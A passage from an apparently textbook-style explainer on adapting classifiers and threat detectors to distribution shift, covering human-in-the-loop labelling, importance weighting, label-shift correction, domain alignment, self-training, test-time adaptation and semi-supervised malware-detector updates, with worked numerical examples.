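| A relation appears | Adware now counts as harmful | Copy the adware examples into "harmful" |
| A relation disappears | Adware no longer counts as harmful | Remove the adware examples from "harmful" |

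When a policy change affects a whole class, one answer can replace thousands of new labels. The operators would still have to relabel items individually if the new policy covered only some adware.

In tests on three datasets, the system asked the user an average of 1.54 times per run. With several changes in a row, it improved F1 over its automatic competitors by up to 10% on one dataset and 5% on another. On a dataset of handwritten characters, where the statistical test often missed the changes, asking the user did not help in the tests with a single change. The "user" was a program that always answered correctly, so real operators might well do worse. Bontempelli and colleagues left out the addition of new classes because it is simple when every item arrives with its correct label, which was true in their tests but is not true for a deployed detector.

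### Wildlife cameras

Ecologists had a practical reason to combine human and automatic labelling, because a survey with about 80 cameras can produce millions of images a year. Miao, Liu and colleagues estimated in *Iterative Human and Automated Identification of Wildlife Images* (2021) that one expert would need about 200 working days to label a million images. They used 630,544 images from 60 cameras in Gorongosa National Park, Mozambique. Baboons, warthogs and waterbuck made up more than 60% of the animal images, and only 22 images showed pangolins.

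The researchers identified 55 categories, including empty images, and used the 41 most common as classes. They divided the images at random into two groups to imitate two periods of data collection. They first trained a network on 26 categories from the first group, then used images from the 14 rarest categories to teach it to give unfamiliar images a high energy. The second group contained 15 further categories that the network had not been trained on. If an image's energy was low enough, the system accepted the network's prediction as a pseudo-label, and people labelled the remaining images. The researchers then retrained the network on both kinds of label, using a technique that helps it learn rare classes.

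The network made confident predictions for 78.7% of the new images, so people had to label only the other 21.3%. Of the confident predictions, 92.4% were correct. After retraining, the network's accuracy averaged 77.2% across the 41 categories, compared with 75.8% for an ordinary network retrained on human labels for every image. On the 15 new categories, it averaged 68.1%, compared with 63.9% for the ordinary network.

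These averages count every category equally, so they hide a loss of accuracy on the common ones. Compared with full human labelling, accuracy fell from 84.5% to 72.3% for bushbuck and from 87.4% to 79.7% for warthogs. If each category counts in proportion to its training images, overall accuracy drops from about 88% to 82%. That may be a good trade for an ecologist looking for rare animals, but a detector whose common class is "harmless" would raise many more false alarms.

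In the first period, energy flagged 90.1% of images from the 14 rare categories as unfamiliar, while ordinary softmax confidence flagged 59.3%. However, the network had already trained on other images from those categories. Energy flagged 75.7% of images from the 15 categories that the network had not trained on. The rate varied by species, from 157 of 165 images of slender mongooses to 48 of 99 images of samango monkeys. The other 51 monkey images entered retraining with pseudo-labels from other categories, though the system updated its pseudo-labels during training.

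Miao and colleagues then ran the system on 623,333 later images from the same park, and it again flagged 21.3% of them for human labelling. At the estimated labelling speed, this would take about 27 days instead of the 125 needed to label every image, or somewhat longer if the flagged images are harder than average. Experts checked 1,000 of the system's confident answers and found 88.6% correct, so about 56,000 of the labels it accepted were probably wrong. The researchers recommend regular random checks, which would show whether this number was growing.

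The later images included two species new to the system. Leopards had returned to the park on their own, and conservationists had reintroduced African wild dogs. The system flagged 20 of 24 wild dog images and four of five leopard images. But it flagged about 133,000 images in all, many of them probably dark or partly hidden views of familiar animals. People checking all of these would eventually find the wild dogs, but grouping similar images first might have revealed them much sooner.

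Adding new animals to a classifier was still difficult in late 2025, according to *ShadowWolf* (2025), a paper on recognising wolves. *Scout* (Rastikerdar, Guan and Ganesan, 2026) replaces the human labeller with a language model that can interpret images. A small classifier on the camera handles familiar species and sends unfamiliar images to the language model, which names the animal. The system then downloads up to 250 public photographs of that species, pastes the animals onto empty scenes from the same camera, and retrains the classifier.

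At 30 camera sites, the small classifier started with ten species. Its accuracy on other species was 54% to 59%, depending on the region, compared with 57% to 65% when the language model classified every image. So most of the errors would have remained without the small classifier. When the language model gives a wrong name, the classifier learns a wrong class, and no person checks the name. The method relies on public photographs of animals that already have names, whereas for a new malware family, operators usually have to supply both the name and the examples.

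Longer class lists can also make models perform worse. *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition* (2026) found that every model did worse when it had to choose from 1,096 classes instead of only the species known at each camera. A team that adds classes should also remove those it no longer needs.

### Separate models for what operators have taught

Instead of adding a class to the main classifier, a team can train another model for it. The old classifier doesn't change, so adding the class can't make it worse at recognising the old ones. *Improving the Efficiency of Human-in-the-Loop Systems* (Jakubik, Weber and colleagues, 2023) calls these additional models "artificial experts". Each covers a set of related classes that people have labelled, and has a novelty test to decide whether an item belongs to that set. If exactly one model accepts an item,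 that model classifies it. If none or several do, a person classifies the item and can start a new model.

The main classifier in their experiment knew ten kinds of everyday object, such as cars and aeroplanes. The new items were clothes, handwritten digits and house numbers, with one additional model for each collection. A model joined the system once its accuracy on test items exceeded 95%. After 30 rounds of labelling, the researchers compared three ways of assigning items to the models, and scored each by its accuracy minus half the share of items that went to a person:

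| System | Items sent to a person | Accuracy | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No additional models | 73% | 75% | 0.39 |
| Novelty test (ODIN) | 27% | 74% | 0.61 |
| Novelty test (Mahalanobis distance) | 39% | 92% | 0.73 |
| Separate model that assigns items | 0% | 92% | 0.92 |

The system with the best score no longer asked people anything. That works only while no further class appears, and Jakubik and colleagues acknowledge that the assigning model is poor at spotting new classes until people have labelled enough examples. For a detector facing attackers, the Mahalanobis version is the safer choice despite its lower score. The test was also easy in other ways, since the simulated person never made a mistake and digits look nothing like cars. The approach still beat a system without additional models when the new classes were more similar to the old ones, such as trucks and cars.

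### Defining a visual class in minutes

Sometimes people know what they want to find before they have any labelled examples. *Agile Modeling*, by Stretcu, Vendrow and colleagues, describes a tool that lets someone without technical training create an image classifier for their own class. For "gourmet tuna", a user might enter "seared tuna" as a matching phrase and "canned tuna" as a non-matching one. An existing model that represents images and text in the same space finds matching pictures, and the user marks 100 of them as right or wrong. The tool trains a small classifier on these labels, uses uncertainty sampling to pick 100 more images for the user to mark, and repeats this for five rounds. It also adds 500,000 random images as negative examples without anyone checking them, which does little harm if the class is rare.

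Fourteen people each built a classifier for a different class. Labelling 100 images took just under three minutes on average, and the whole process took 24 minutes. The researchers measured quality by the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision across all levels of recall. On this measure, the classifiers were at least 3% better than the existing image-text model used directly after five minutes, and 16% better after 24 minutes. A simulation with 100 other classes and labels from an existing dataset also showed clear gains.

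For the classes that were hardest for the image-text model, 600 labels from the tool's user also produced a better classifier than 3,000 from hired workers who had read the user's instructions. The users also labelled the test images, so the experiment measured agreement with their own idea of the class, which is the right standard if they define the class. By the same reasoning, whoever defines a new class of prohibited posts should label its first examples themselves.

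About half of the test images belonged to the target class, so a classifier's precision would be much lower in a stream where only 0.3% of items belong to it. The speed also depends on having a model that already represents the data well. Such models exist for everyday photographs, but a team working with sonar images or program code may first have to train one.

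## Adapting without new labels

Operators can label only a small part of the stream, and some labels take months to arrive. Several methods adjust a detector using only unlabelled items, which are plentiful (100,000 a month in the running example). As Garg and colleagues proved for accuracy estimates, unlabelled items provide information about P(x) but not P(y given x), so every method has to assume something about how the two are connected. A method can recover much of the lost accuracy if its assumption holds, but otherwise it can make the detector worse, and the unlabelled items may not show that this has happened.

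### Giving old examples new weights

Importance weighting is a remedy for covariate shift. It keeps the old labels but makes an old example count for more in training if items like it have become more common. The weight is

w(x) = P_new(x) / P_old(x)

Suppose loss(x) is the average penalty for the detector's answer on items with features x. The average penalty on new items is then

Σ P_new(x) loss(x) = Σ P_old(x) w(x) loss(x)

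so a weighted average over old examples gives the penalty on new ones. This works only if loss(x) is the same in both periods, which requires P(y given x) to stay the same.

Nobody knows P_new and P_old, but a domain classifier can estimate their ratio:

1. Train a classifier to tell old items from an equal number of new ones.
2. For each old labelled example, take the probability d that the classifier gives to "new", and set the weight to d / (1 − d). An example with d = 0.8 gets a weight of 4.
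3. Retrain the detector, multiplying each example's penalty by its weight.

Suppose a navy has 1,000 labelled sonar images, 900 of sand and 100 of rock, and its drone now surveys an area that is 30% sand and 70% rock. Each sand image gets a weight of 0.3 / 0.9 = 1/3 and each rock image a weight of 0.7 / 0.1 = 7. The weighted training data then match the new area's proportions of sand and rock, but the 100 rock images carry 70% of the weight. The effective sample size, a common measure of how much information remains, is (Σw)² / Σw² = 1,000² / 5,000 = 200, so the weighted data contain about as much information as 200 equally weighted images.

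If the drone reaches a muddy seabed and the old images don't include one, the method has no relevant examples to give more weight to. The same problem arises with the new attack in the running example. If the attack resembles some harmless items, the method will even give those old harmless examples more weight, which makes the detector more likely to classify such items as harmless.

The method also needs the old training data, so *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse* (Nielen, Ambekar and colleagues, 2026) rules it out for teams that have only the finished model.

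### Correcting for a change in the share of threats

Label shift leaves recall and the false positive rate unchanged, so the share of items that the detector flags depends only on s, the share of harmful items:

flag rate = s × recall + (1 − s) × false positive rate

Solving for s gives

s = (flag rate − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate)

Suppose the detector has a recall of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.01, and it flags 5.45% of this month's items. The estimated harmful share is (0.0545 − 0.01) / (0.9 − 0.01) = 5%. For more than two classes, the method of Lipton and colleagues does the same calculation with a confusion matrix, a table of how often the classifier assigns each class to items of each true class.

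The team can then correct the scores without retraining. Hu and Barria (2025), in *Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors*, give the formula for any number of classes. For two classes, it is

new score = a f / (a f + b (1 − f))

where f is the old score, a is the new harmful share divided by the old one, and b is the same ratio for harmless items. If the detector learned at a harmful share of 1% and the share is now 5%, then a = 5 and b = 0.95 / 0.99 = 0.96. An item with a score of 0.20 now gets 1 / (1 + 0.77) = 0.57. The item itself looks the same, but it has crossed the threshold of 0.5 because attacks are now more common.

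Another way to estimate the new share uses the scores themselves, and needs them to be accurate probabilities:

1. Start with the old share.
2. Correct every new item's score for the current estimate of the share.
3. Take the average corrected score as the next estimate.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimate stops changing.

This is an example of expectation-maximization, a general method for estimating hidden quantities. Hu and Barria add a prior, a starting belief about which class shares are plausible, and adjust it as the estimate develops. On two large image collections with very uneven classes, their estimates were up to 40% closer in KL divergence to the true shares than those of earlier methods. A version that updates after each item, which suits a continuous stream, produced estimates up to 12% closer.

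Both ways of estimating the harmful share fail when the detector stops recognising some of the threats. In the month of the new attack, the detector flags 1,680 of 100,000 items, or 1.68%. The formula gives (0.0168 − 0.01) / 0.89 = 0.0076, so the team would conclude that the harmful share has fallen from 1% to 0.76%. The share is still 1%, and the estimate is too low because recall has dropped from 90% to 69% while the formula still uses 90%.

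The estimate also looks precise. With 100,000 items, chance moves it by only about 0.05 percentage points, so more data wouldn't help. Applying the correction would do further harm by lowering every score. An item at 0.50 would drop to 0.43, and the detector would stop flagging it.

A small change in the false positive rate can also mislead. If changes in harmless software raise the false positive rate from 1% to 1.2% in an ordinary month, the flag rate rises to 2.09% and the estimated share to 1.22%. The estimate would be 22% higher than usual even though the true share had not changed.

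Correcting for a shift that hasn't happened can also reduce accuracy. *Order-Aware Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) tested this with an image classifier trained on data in which five of the ten classes were scarce. Dividing out the old class shares helped when the new stream was roughly balanced but did harm when the stream kept the old imbalance, because favouring the common classes was still correct. A team should check a sample of labels before it applies a correction, especially one that lowers the scores.

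### Making old and new items look alike

Alignment methods change the detector's internal representation, φ(x), so that old and new items look alike to it. If harmless apps switch to a new software library, for instance, the representation should ignore the library and keep the features that still separate harmful from harmless. The aim is

P_old(φ(x)) = P_new(φ(x))

The usual way to get there is adversarial training, in which two networks work against each other:

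1. An encoder turns old and new items into points φ(x).
2. A discriminator learns to guess from φ(x) whether an item is old or new.
3. The detector learns to classify the old items from their labels.
4. The encoder learns to help the detector and to mislead the discriminator, by minimising (detector's loss on old items) − c × (discriminator's loss), where c sets the balance between the two.

Training repeats these steps until the discriminator can do little better than guess. *Revisiting Concept Drift in Windows Malware Detection* applies this approach to control flow graphs, which show the order in which parts of a program can run, but it also uses labels for a few new samples.

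Alignment rests on a bound that Ben-David and colleagues proved in 2010. For any classifier of a given type,

error on new items ≤ error on old items + D + λ

The team can measure the error on old items because it has their labels. D measures how different the old and new items are. It compares how often two classifiers of this type disagree on old items and on new ones, and takes the largest gap over all pairs. The team can estimate D from unlabelled items because disagreement doesn't depend on the right answers. λ is the lowest total of old error and new error that any single classifier of this type can reach. The team can't calculate λ without labels for the new items, because it includes the error on them.

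Users of alignment therefore have to assume that λ is small, meaning that one classifier could do well on both old and new items. Alignment lowers D, but it can also raise λ. If the encoder places the new attacks exactly where the harmless items are, D shrinks, but no classifier that uses these points can tell the two apart. The bound is also a weak guarantee for rare threats, because missing all of them would hardly raise the error.

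Alignment causes problems when the share of threats differs between the old and new data. If half of the old items are threats and almost none of the new ones are, matching the two sets as a whole pushes many harmless new items towards the old threats.

### From staged luggage to real luggage

Airport X-ray data have this imbalance. *Background Adaptive Faster R-CNN for Semi-Supervised Convolutional Object Detection of Threats* (Sigman, Spell and colleagues, 2020) describes a detector for guns, knives, blunt objects and liquids in carry-on bags. Contractors packed bags with threats, scanned them and labelled the images. Unlabelled scans of real passengers' bags were much cheaper to collect, and the researchers assumed that none of them contained a threat. This is reasonable for guns, since US checkpoints found 4,432 firearms among roughly a billion passengers in 2019, but that count doesn't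 include knives or liquids.

If the real bags are added to the training data as harmless examples, the detector might well miss a real gun, because every threat in its training data is in a staged bag. When the researchers tried this approach, the detector raised no false alarms on real bags that it hadn't trained on. They concluded that it had learned to recognise real scans and suppress every detection in them. It could have distinguished them from staged scans by noise at the edges of the image, traces of a particular laboratory scanner or bags queued close together.

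Their solution was to align only the background. If real bags contain no threats, then the features of real bags should match those of the harmless parts of staged bags:

P_real(φ) = P_staged(φ given background)

The detector first proposed regions of an image that might contain an object. In staged images, the researchers discarded the proposed regions that overlapped a labelled threat. They trained one discriminator to distinguish the remaining staged regions from real ones, and another to do the same for small patches across the whole image. They trained the encoder to make both discriminators misclassify, while still training the detector to find threats using the labels on the staged images.

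The researchers trained on two datasets. The smaller had more than 6,000 labelled images and more than 35,000 images of real bags, and the larger had more than 19,000 and 70,000. Average precision on staged images held out from training rose for seven of the eight combinations of dataset and threat. The largest gain was for guns in the smaller dataset, from 0.931 to 0.955. Average precision for knives, the hardest class in both datasets, rose from 0.832 to 0.839 in one dataset and from 0.894 to 0.914 in the other.

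These gains are modest and come from staged bags. The aim was to reduce false alarms on real luggage, but the researchers withheld those results for security reasons. The study succeeded in using alignment to make unlabelled real scans usable without harming detection of staged threats. A new kind of weapon in real luggage would still be a problem, because the method would treat it as background.

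### Learning from the detector's own answers

Self-training replaces the missing labels with the detector's own confident answers. For a confidence threshold τ, the rule is

pseudo-label = the most likely class, if its probability is at least τ; otherwise none

The team classifies the new items, adds those with high-confidence predictions to the training data with their pseudo-labels, retrains, and repeats with the next batch.

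Retraining a classifier on its own confident answers, called pseudo-labels, can work if those answers are nearly always right, which is most plausible when the data change gradually. *ADAPT* (Alam, Piplai and Rastogi, 2025) illustrates this with two groups of points that slowly rotate around a centre. A fixed boundary between the groups ends up misclassifying most points. If the classifier retrains after each small rotation, most of its pseudo-labels are right each time and the boundary turns with the data. But if the points jumped to their final position at once, most of the pseudo-labels would be wrong.

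A new type of attack is a jump. Suppose the detector confidently scores 200 of the 240 new attacks it missed as harmless. Self-training adds those 200 to the training data as harmless examples, and adds at most the 60 it caught as harmful ones. At most 23% (60 of 260) of the examples of this type would then be labeled harmful, so the retrained detector would tend to call such attacks harmless. The next month, it would catch fewer of them, and self-training would label more of them harmless.

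Checking the average accuracy of the pseudo-labels wouldn't reveal the problem. If 90,000 items received the pseudo-label "harmless" and all 310 missed attacks were among them, 99.7% of those pseudo-labels would still be right.

This kind of feedback loop caused the Android malware detector DroidEvolver to fail. According to *MORPH* (Alam and colleagues, 2024), DroidEvolver combines the weighted scores of five linear models and updates them as new apps arrive. It uses pseudo-labels for these updates, so it needs no outside labels after its initial training. In *Investigating Labelless Drift Adaptation for Malware Detection*, Kan, Pendlebury and colleagues (2021) removed sources of bias from the original evaluation and found that the detector's performance soon collapsed because training on its own labels corrupted the model. One of these biases, according to *MORPH*, was an unrealistic ratio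 of harmless apps to malware.

Kan and colleagues built a more robust version, DroidEvolver++, and still considered pseudo-labels promising if a system used only high-quality ones. In later tests reported in *MORPH*, the linear models in DroidEvolver++ did poorly once the apps had changed, and updating them with pseudo-labels lowered F1 by a further 2.65%.

Alam and colleagues tried to break the loop in several ways. Malware changes faster than harmless software, so a detector's confidence in its malware answers falls faster, and a single threshold would gradually remove malware from the pseudo-labelled data. ADAPT therefore has a separate threshold for each class and updates it every month:

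new threshold = a × (average confidence in this class) + (1 − a) × (old threshold)

If a = 0.5, the old threshold is 0.9 and the average confidence is 0.7, the new threshold is 0.8. The system also trains on blends of pairs of examples, which makes its confidence less extreme. It always keeps the original human labels in the training data.

The table gives average F1 scores in percent. All columns except DroidEvolver++ use XGBoost, a popular method that combines many decision trees.

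| Test data | No retraining | DroidEvolver++ | ADAPT | Retraining on true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Android apps, 2020–21 | 44.9 | 34.7 | 57.1 | 68.3 |
| Android apps, 2013–18 | 66.5 | 42.3 | 73.2 | 85.5 |
| Windows programs, 2020 | 99.2 | 90.8 | 99.6 | 99.6 |
| Windows programs, 2018 | 92.3 | 76.9 | 93.5 | 93.1 |
| PDF files, 2012 | 97.9 | 60.8 | 98.6 | 99.2 |

On four of the five datasets, DroidEvolver++ did worse than all three detectors that Alam and colleagues left unchanged. Another self-training method, an adaptive random forest, ended up flagging 92% of harmless files in the 2018 Windows data. ADAPT did better than no retraining in every comparison, but the gains were large only for Android, where true labels would have helped much more. On the newer Android apps, the unchanged detector missed 66% of malware, ADAPT missed 57%, and a detector retrained on true labels missed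 41%.

Alam and colleagues also used labels to choose ADAPT's settings, including the thresholds. They tested 200 random combinations on labelled data that in most cases came from the months after the training period. A team with no recent labels would have to guess these settings and might do worse.

For Windows malware, *LFreeDA* (2025) first aligns old and new programs, then generates pseudo-labels from the aligned model. It avoids repeated rounds of self-training so that mistakes can't build up. But the pseudo-labels still depend on the alignment, so malware that the encoder places among harmless programs would be labeled harmless.

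### Adjusting the detector while it works

Test-time adaptation changes a deployed model on the very items it is classifying. The best-known method, Tent, dates from 2021 and lowers the entropy of the model's predictions, so that the model becomes more certain. For a batch of B items, it minimises

H = −(1/B) Σᵢ Σₖ pₖ(xᵢ) log pₖ(xᵢ)

where pₖ(xᵢ) is the probability of class k for item i.

Tent leaves most of the network alone and changes only its normalisation layers. These layers keep signals within a steady range by subtracting their mean, dividing by their standard deviation, multiplying by a number γ and adding a number β. For each batch, Tent goes through these steps:

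1. Recompute the means and standard deviations from the new batch, in place of those from training.
2. Classify the items and calculate H.
3. Change each γ and β slightly in the direction that lowers H.
4. Keep the changes and move on to the next batch.

Lowering the entropy of a model's predictions relies on the assumption, described in *WISE-ATTA* (2026), that many shifts mainly reduce the model's confidence without changing the class it predicts. Fog might lower the score for a real mine from 0.95 to 0.60, and lowering the entropy would correctly raise it again. But if a new attack scores 0.08, the model already predicts the wrong class, and lowering the entropy moves the score closer to zero.

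Tent can work very well on images. Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026), in *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, tested it on small photographs with 15 kinds of artificial damage, such as noise, blur and fog, each at five strengths. Average accuracy rose from 73.5% to 86.8%. On the hardest of the 75 conditions, a severe form of noise, it rose from 27% to 67%. Recomputing the means and standard deviations alone added 12.2 points to the average, and lowering the entropy added another 1.1.

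Tent did worse than the unchanged model in six of the 75 conditions. All six were mild changes in brightness, fog, contrast or focus, where the unchanged model was at least 90% accurate. With the mildest change in brightness, for example, accuracy fell by 1.14 points. The researchers also ran 256 batches in a row without resetting the model and saw no collapse.

### When adaptation destroys a working model

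Conditions outside the laboratory can be much less favourable. Niu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Adapt in the Wild*, ran Tent on severely damaged photographs from 1,000 classes and varied how the images arrived. A common type of network got 18.0% of them right without adaptation. With Tent, it got 2.1% right when the images arrived one class at a time, and 0.1% when they arrived singly instead of in batches.

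The normalisation step explains much of this. If a batch contains only one class, its mean describes that class, and subtracting the mean removes much of what distinguishes the class from others. The same could happen to a detector during a wave of similar attacks. A single image also provides too little data to estimate a mean and standard deviation reliably.

Networks that normalise each item separately did better, but not reliably. When Niu and colleagues mixed all 15 kinds of severe damage in one stream, Tent lowered the accuracy of one such network from 30.6% to 13.4%, and of another from 29.9% to 16.5%. With milder damage, Tent raised the second network's accuracy from 53.8% to 70.2%.

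The worst failures end in collapse, where the model gives nearly every item the same answer. Nielen and colleagues traced how this happens with tissue images from different hospitals. A tumour detector trained at one hospital faced images from two others, about half of which showed tumours:

| | True share of tumours | Flagged before adaptation | Flagged after adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital 4 | 50.2% | 37.2% | 47.6% |
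| Hospital 5 | 50.4% | 15.0% | 0.0% |

At hospital 4, lowering the entropy with Tent almost corrected the detector's bias. At hospital 5, where differences in the images had already moved most tumours to the "normal" side of the boundary, the same procedure produced a detector that never found a tumour. Tent leaves the boundary in place and moves items that lie close together further into the class that most of them already have, so a large enough initial error grows. A model that has collapsed to a single class is also completely confident, so a monitor based on confidence would rate it as excellent.

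Several successors to Tent try to prevent this. Niu and colleagues' method skips items with high entropy, updates the model in a way that is less sensitive to noisy items, and restores the original model if the average entropy becomes suspiciously low. An extended version also penalises representations that favour particular classes. On images that arrived class by class, it raised a network's accuracy from 30.6% without adaptation to 51.7%.

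Skipping uncertain items is less helpful for a detector with two classes. The usual limit is 40% of the highest possible entropy, so the detector would learn only from items with scores below about 0.08 or above about 0.92. New attacks that it classifies as harmless with high confidence would pass this filter. Filters can also leave few items to learn from. In Guha Majumdar and Saha's test, the results of a method with such a filter differed by only 0.09 points on average from those of just recomputing the means and standard deviations.

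Nielen and colleagues instead give rarely predicted classes more influence. With K classes, they multiply each item's entropy by

1 / (K × share of items that get the same predicted class)

On average over all pairs of hospitals, this raised balanced accuracy, the mean of the accuracies for each class, from 87.4% to 96.5%, while Tent reached only 87.9%. But about half of these images showed tumours, whereas the threats our detector looks for are rare. In the month of the new attack, it flags 1.68% of items, so the method would give each flagged item nearly 60 times the weight of an unflagged one. Since 990 of the 1,680 flagged items are false alarms, the method would mostly make the detector more confident in its false alarms.

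Some successors to Tent also made results worse in these medical tests. DeYO lowered balanced accuracy on another set of tumour images from 86.6% to 76.1%, though it improved results on other data. Nielen and colleagues' own method lowered balanced accuracy from 37.2% to 36.5% for one network that classified brain tumours. Niu and colleagues' original method matched the unchanged model in seven of eight comparisons and did better in the other.

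Most of this evidence comes from images. *MADCAT* (2025), which adapts a malware detector during use, reports that few studies have tried test-time adaptation on malware. Artificial noise and fog are also an easier test than changes made by attackers, because they alter how an object looks but aren't designed to make it resemble something else.

### Checking a method before using it

Benchmark rankings are a poor guide to choosing a method. Adaptation delays each answer, so Sreeram, Kwon and Mascolo (2026), in *Tempora*, compared 11 methods under time limits. In 240 of their tests on damaged photographs, the method that won most often without time limits lost 211 times. No method was best throughout. If adaptation makes a system skip half its batches, it must double the accuracy on the rest to match the unchanged model. A phone that checks apps as they are installed, or a drone with a small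 battery, may do better with a simple method or none.

A team can also check whether a method does harm when the data need no correction. *Tail Cues, Principal Corrections* (2026) tested its adaptation method on 5,000 undamaged photographs with the usual mix of classes, and on streams in which some classes were up to 100 times as common as others. Neither set of data had anything to repair, so ideally accuracy would not change. It moved by less than half a percentage point, even with the most uneven classes. For a detector, the team should compare recall and the false positive rate instead of accuracy.

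Running the adapted detector beside an unchanged copy is safer than replacing the original. Suppose the two versions disagree on 400 of the month's 100,000 items. Operators could label all 400 in five days at 80 a day, and the team would then know exactly how many attacks each version catches that the other misses. The team still needs its random audit to find attacks that both versions miss.

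## Combining a few human labels with many unlabelled examples

Human labels are scarce, and the more plentiful pseudo-labels repeat the detector's mistakes. Semi-supervised learning trains on a few labelled and many unlabelled examples together, using the human labels to make the pseudo-labels more accurate. In the running example, operators label about 2,200 items a month (the 1,680 alerts and 500 unflagged items), and a semi-supervised method could also learn from the other 97,800.

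### Why the human labels come first

Minnei, Manca and colleagues (2026), in *Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time*, update a detector in this order:

1. A selection rule picks a small share of the new items, and operators label them.
2. The team retrains the detector on the old data and the new labels.
3. The retrained detector scores the remaining items and assigns pseudo-labels to those it is most confident about.
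4. The team trains the final detector on the old data, the human labels and the pseudo-labels.

By step 3, the detector has partly adapted to the new data, so fewer of its pseudo-labels should be wrong.

Suppose operators have labelled 65 of the 300 new attacks: the 60 among the alerts and five others. If the old detector assigned the pseudo-labels, only about a quarter of the labelled examples of the attack would have the right label, much as in the earlier self-training example. Suppose instead that the team retrains the detector before assigning pseudo-labels, and the new detector labels 120 of the other 235 attacks as harmful and 40 as harmless with high confidence. Then 185 of the 225 labels, or 82%, are right. The improvement depends on how much the detector learns from the 65 human-labelled examples. If it still can't tell the attack from harmless items, retraining first makes no difference.

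Minnei and colleagues didn't test the reverse order, so the case for this one rests on the argument and not on a measurement.

### How far a few labels go

Minnei and colleagues tested eight selection rules and two kinds of self-training, separately and together. Their Windows data, from the public EMBER collection, contained 1.5 million programs from 2017 and 2018, about half of them malicious. The detector trained on the first month and then received new programs month by month. The Android data contained 75,000 apps for training and 137,500 for testing, in ten quarterly batches, with nine harmless apps for every malicious one. The stated training period runs to 2021, but testing starts in January 2020. If those dates are right, the detector trained on apps from much of the test period, which would make the Android test easier.

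They used a random forest, which averages the answers of many decision trees, on both datasets. On the Android data they also used a linear support vector machine, which separates the classes with a flat boundary. They compared all detectors at a false positive rate of 1%, so no method could look better just by flagging more items. The two baselines were a detector that was never retrained and one that was retrained on the true label of every new item.

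On the Windows data, F1 was 66.3 without retraining and 91.4 with every item labelled. The selection rules fell between these in most cases:

| Selection rule | 1% labelled | 2% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 68.3 | 71.4 | 85.3 | 90.4 |
| BADGE | 78.3 | 81.9 | 86.5 | 90.3 |
| CLUE | 71.3 | 76.8 | 83.1 | 87.6 |
| Random | 76.7 | 81.4 | 83.1 | 86.5 |
| CoreSet | 64.8 | 64.8 | 74.1 | 82.1 |

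Entropy was the best rule for choosing 10% of the examples to label, and it left the detector only one point short of full labelling. But at 1% and 2%, entropy was much worse than random selection. BADGE, which selects examples for both uncertainty and variety, did well at every percentage tested, so it is the safer choice for a team that can label very little.

For the Android support vector machine, F1 was 80.0 without retraining and 85.4 with full labelling, and BADGE reached 86.3 with 10% of the labels. Random selection performed poorly here. A 1% budget is about 140 apps a quarter, and a random draw of that size would include only about 14 malicious apps.

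With a 1% labelling budget, some selection rules gave worse results than not retraining the detector at all. CoreSet was worse on both datasets, and random selection lowered the Android support vector machine's F1 from 80.0 to 78.5. Minnei and colleagues suggest that a very small batch can contain too many harmless items or outliers to be representative, and so shift the decision boundary in the wrong direction.

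Small losses may be due to chance, though. Entropy, margin and least confidence rank items identically when there are only two classes, yet at 1% the Android random forest's F1 differed by up to 2.2 points between them. The evidence against CoreSet is stronger because the random forest still scored below the unchanged detector at 2% on both datasets.

Even 10% is a lot of labelling. In the running example, it means 10,000 items a month, which would take six analysts labelling 80 items a day each.

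### What pseudo-labels added

Self-training alone made the detector worse. Minnei and colleagues assigned pseudo-labels to between 10% and 80% of each batch, using either the same confidence threshold for both classes or separate thresholds. The version with separate thresholds took the most confident malware predictions first, then filled the rest of the quota with the most confident harmless ones. On the Windows data, F1 was between 54.6 and 60.9, compared with 66.3 for the detector that never retrained. Recall fell from 56.6% to between 47% and 52%.

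On the Android data, the losses ranged from almost nothing to more than nine points. The support vector machine with separate thresholds and a quota of 80% had the largest loss, with an F1 of 70.7.

Pseudo-labels helped when operators had labelled some items first, mainly at labelling budgets below 2%. On Android, the best combination at a 1% budget was BADGE plus pseudo-labels for 20% of the batch. On Windows, the best at a 2% budget was BADGE plus pseudo-labels for 10% of the batch. Both combinations had a higher overall F1 than BADGE alone, although the Windows one was slightly worse in some months. The benefit shrank as operators labelled more items, and wrong pseudo-labels could cancel it out.

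These combinations were chosen from many because they had the highest F1 in the test itself, so a team that has to choose in advance should expect lower scores. According to the paper, the combination saves up to 90% of the labelling, but human labels alone had already performed almost as well as full labelling at a budget of 10%.

To see why some updates worked better, Minnei and colleagues tested whether each feature's values were significantly higher in malicious or in harmless files, first in the training data and then in the next batch. Their stability score is the share of features that kept their association with a class minus the share that changed it. The score's correlation with F1 was 0.72 on Windows and 0.58 on Android. The score needs labels for the new batch, so it is more useful for explaining a failure than for predicting one.

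### FixMatch

Ordinary self-training gives the detector back an answer it was already sure of, so there is little new to learn. FixMatch, a method from computer vision, makes the task harder. For each unlabelled item x, it goes through these steps:

1. Change x slightly and let the model classify the result.
2. If the model's confidence is at least τ, usually 0.95, keep the answer as a pseudo-label. Otherwise, ignore the item in this round.
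3. Change x more strongly and train the model to give the same answer for this version.

The total loss is

L = L_labelled + λ L_unlabelled

L_labelled is the usual penalty for wrong answers on labelled items, and λ sets the weight of the penalty on unlabelled items. For a confident item, the unlabelled penalty is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the pseudo-label after the strong change. Suppose a detector is 97% confident that a slightly changed app is malicious, but only 60% confident after the strong change. The penalty is −log 0.60 = 0.51, and training lowers it by raising the detector's confidence above 60%.

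This can teach the detector about new features. Suppose a malicious app steals data both by text message, as older ones did, and through encrypted web requests. The detector already recognises the text messages. If the strong change removes that feature, the detector has to learn to give the same answer from the web requests. If the next version of the malware uses only web requests, the detector has some chance of catching it.

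But the method needs an item that combines old and new features. If a new attack scores 0.08, the detector's confidence that it is harmless is 0.92, which is below FixMatch's threshold, so FixMatch does not train on it. If the attack scored 0.03, FixMatch would train the detector to classify it as harmless.

### Adapting FixMatch to malware

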